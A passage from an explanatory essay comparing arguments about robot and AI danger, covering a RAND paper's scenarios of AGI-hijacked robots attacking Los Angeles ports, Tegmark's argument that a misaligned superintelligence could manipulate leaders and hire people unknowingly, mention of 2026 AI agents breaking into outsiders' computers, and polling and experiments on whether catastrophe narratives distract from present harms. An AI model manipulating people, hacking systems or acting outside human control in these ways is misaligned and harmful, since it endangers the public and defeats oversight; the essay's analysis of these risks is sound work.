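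Some of their cases are weaker than the title suggests. They quote a claim that the robot in Akashi "determined" that pushing Urada into another machine was the best way to remove a threat. An industrial robot in 1981 could not have made that judgment, and Urada himself seems to have switched it on. They suggest that software may have caused the South African deaths, but the official inquiry blamed a broken mechanical connection. The coroner at Pettitt's inquest heard that the surgeon had too little training on the robot.

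These corrections weaken the headline more than the argument, because regulators know how to reduce problems like poor training, a barrier that a worker can jump over and a manufacturer that doesn't report a broken part. A more serious objection is that a regulator who wanted to save the most lives this year would start elsewhere. More than 5,000 Americans die from injuries at work each year, and robots account for one or two of those deaths. Schneier and Ottenheimer could reply that robots are spreading quickly and that rules are easier to write early. That is plausible, but they too would be asking people to act on a forecast.

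*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, openly relies on a forecast. It considers what could happen if someone hijacked large numbers of robots with the help of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Millions of robots might then be "one software update or hack away" from an attack.

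The paper divides the threat by attacker. An individual might use a hijacked robot to stalk or assault someone with less risk of being caught. An organised group could run a campaign of terror, and a hostile state or an AGI outside human control could attack a whole country. In the paper's most detailed scenario, drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks near the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the highways and locomotives block the railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of US container traffic.

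This scenario breaks Munroe's rule, because AGI of that kind is a new technology. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about when it will arrive. Yet parts of the attack need no new invention. Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in 2025, for example, relied on existing drones and human planning. AGI might add the ability to plan many such attacks with little effort and to break into robots that other people have bought. The paper doesn't estimate the size of this marginal risk.

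The paper shows that robots and AI users greatly outnumber American federal employees and soldiers. This count is a poor measure of danger because the robots include household machines, and, as the paper notes, a hacked Roomba can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid.

That observation leads to the paper's most useful proposal, which is that designers should give a robot only the sensors, strength, speed and computing power its job requires, so that whoever takes control of it can't do much harm. Designers don't have to guess who the attacker will be or how clever. This protection is also expensive, because customers want humanoids for their ability to do many jobs. Vermeer and colleagues accept that almost any broad restriction would have an economic cost, and they would reserve outright bans for the most dangerous combinations, such as armed, general-purpose robots in civilian hands.

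Some of their other suggestions could create new common-cause failures. They propose that robots carry a receiver for a wireless shutdown signal, but a thief who stole the codes could stop every robot in a city. They also propose allowing updates only when a robot is plugged into an authorised charging station. That would block an intruder in a nearby car, but the station presumably gets its updates from the manufacturer, so an intruder at the manufacturer could still reach every robot.

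Many people who worry about advanced AI think the danger doesn't depend on robots. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has argued that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would need only an internet connection to cause harm. It could make money on financial markets, manipulate leaders and pay people to do physical work without telling them what the work was for. On this view, restricting robots would do little good, since the AI could get people to do the work instead.

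Existing software partly supports this view. Without bodies, Horizon helped to ruin people and the AI agents of 2026 broke into outsiders' computers. But those agents injured nobody, and Horizon worked through officials who had their own reasons to believe it. Tegmark's argument also depends on more skill at persuasion and planning than any existing system has shown over months against people trying to stop it. The argument may be right about future AI but have little bearing on the machines of 2026.

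Munroe, Schneier and Ottenheimer disagree less than their titles suggest, because robots that kill a few workers every year could still lose a war. Vermeer and colleagues disagree more sharply with Tegmark about whether physical machines limit what a hostile AI could do. They think more capable robots would greatly increase the harm, so limiting the robots is worthwhile, while Tegmark thinks people would supply whatever the AI lacked. The ranking by importance above doesn't fully support either view, because its top four entries are physical machines that are not robots and that people built long before anyone worried about AGI.

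People also disagree about whether worry about superintelligence takes attention away from present harms. Schneier and Ottenheimer imply that it does when they ask why anyone should worry about superintelligence. Researchers have tested part of that claim.

### Do stories of catastrophe distract people from present harms?

In 2012, the year of Munroe's essay, a European Commission survey found that 70% of people in the EU had a positive view of robots. But 60% wanted to ban them from caring for children, elderly people and disabled people. In 2017, when the question also covered artificial intelligence, 61% had a positive view.

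Recent surveys mostly ask about AI rather than robots. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that August, 71% worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77% worried that someone would use it to cause political chaos. In mid-2025, YouGov found that 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race.

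A large minority fears extinction, but more people worry about ordinary harms. The polls worded their questions differently, so small gaps between their percentages mean nothing. All of them took place before AI agents attacked real organisations in the summer of 2026, and opinions may have shifted since.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of catastrophe draws concern away from present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, then said how worried they were about various risks. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder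 to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them much more throughout. If the distraction argument is that a frightening headline makes readers forget present problems, these experiments are good evidence against it.

These results are weaker evidence about films and books that people absorb over many years, since the participants saw a few headlines and answered straight away. Stories about armed robots may also work differently from headlines about AI in general. The stories could lead people to picture the wrong machines even if their overall concern stays the same. For example, someone who expects a metal skeleton because of the *Terminator* films may not think of a faulty update to a car.

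The experiments also measured concern, and people can be very concerned about two things at once. But parliaments have limited days for debate and regulators have limited inspectors, so time spent on superintelligence may leave less for factory robots. A survey of the public can't show whether that happens. To find out, researchers would have to track how legislators and agencies spend their time and money.
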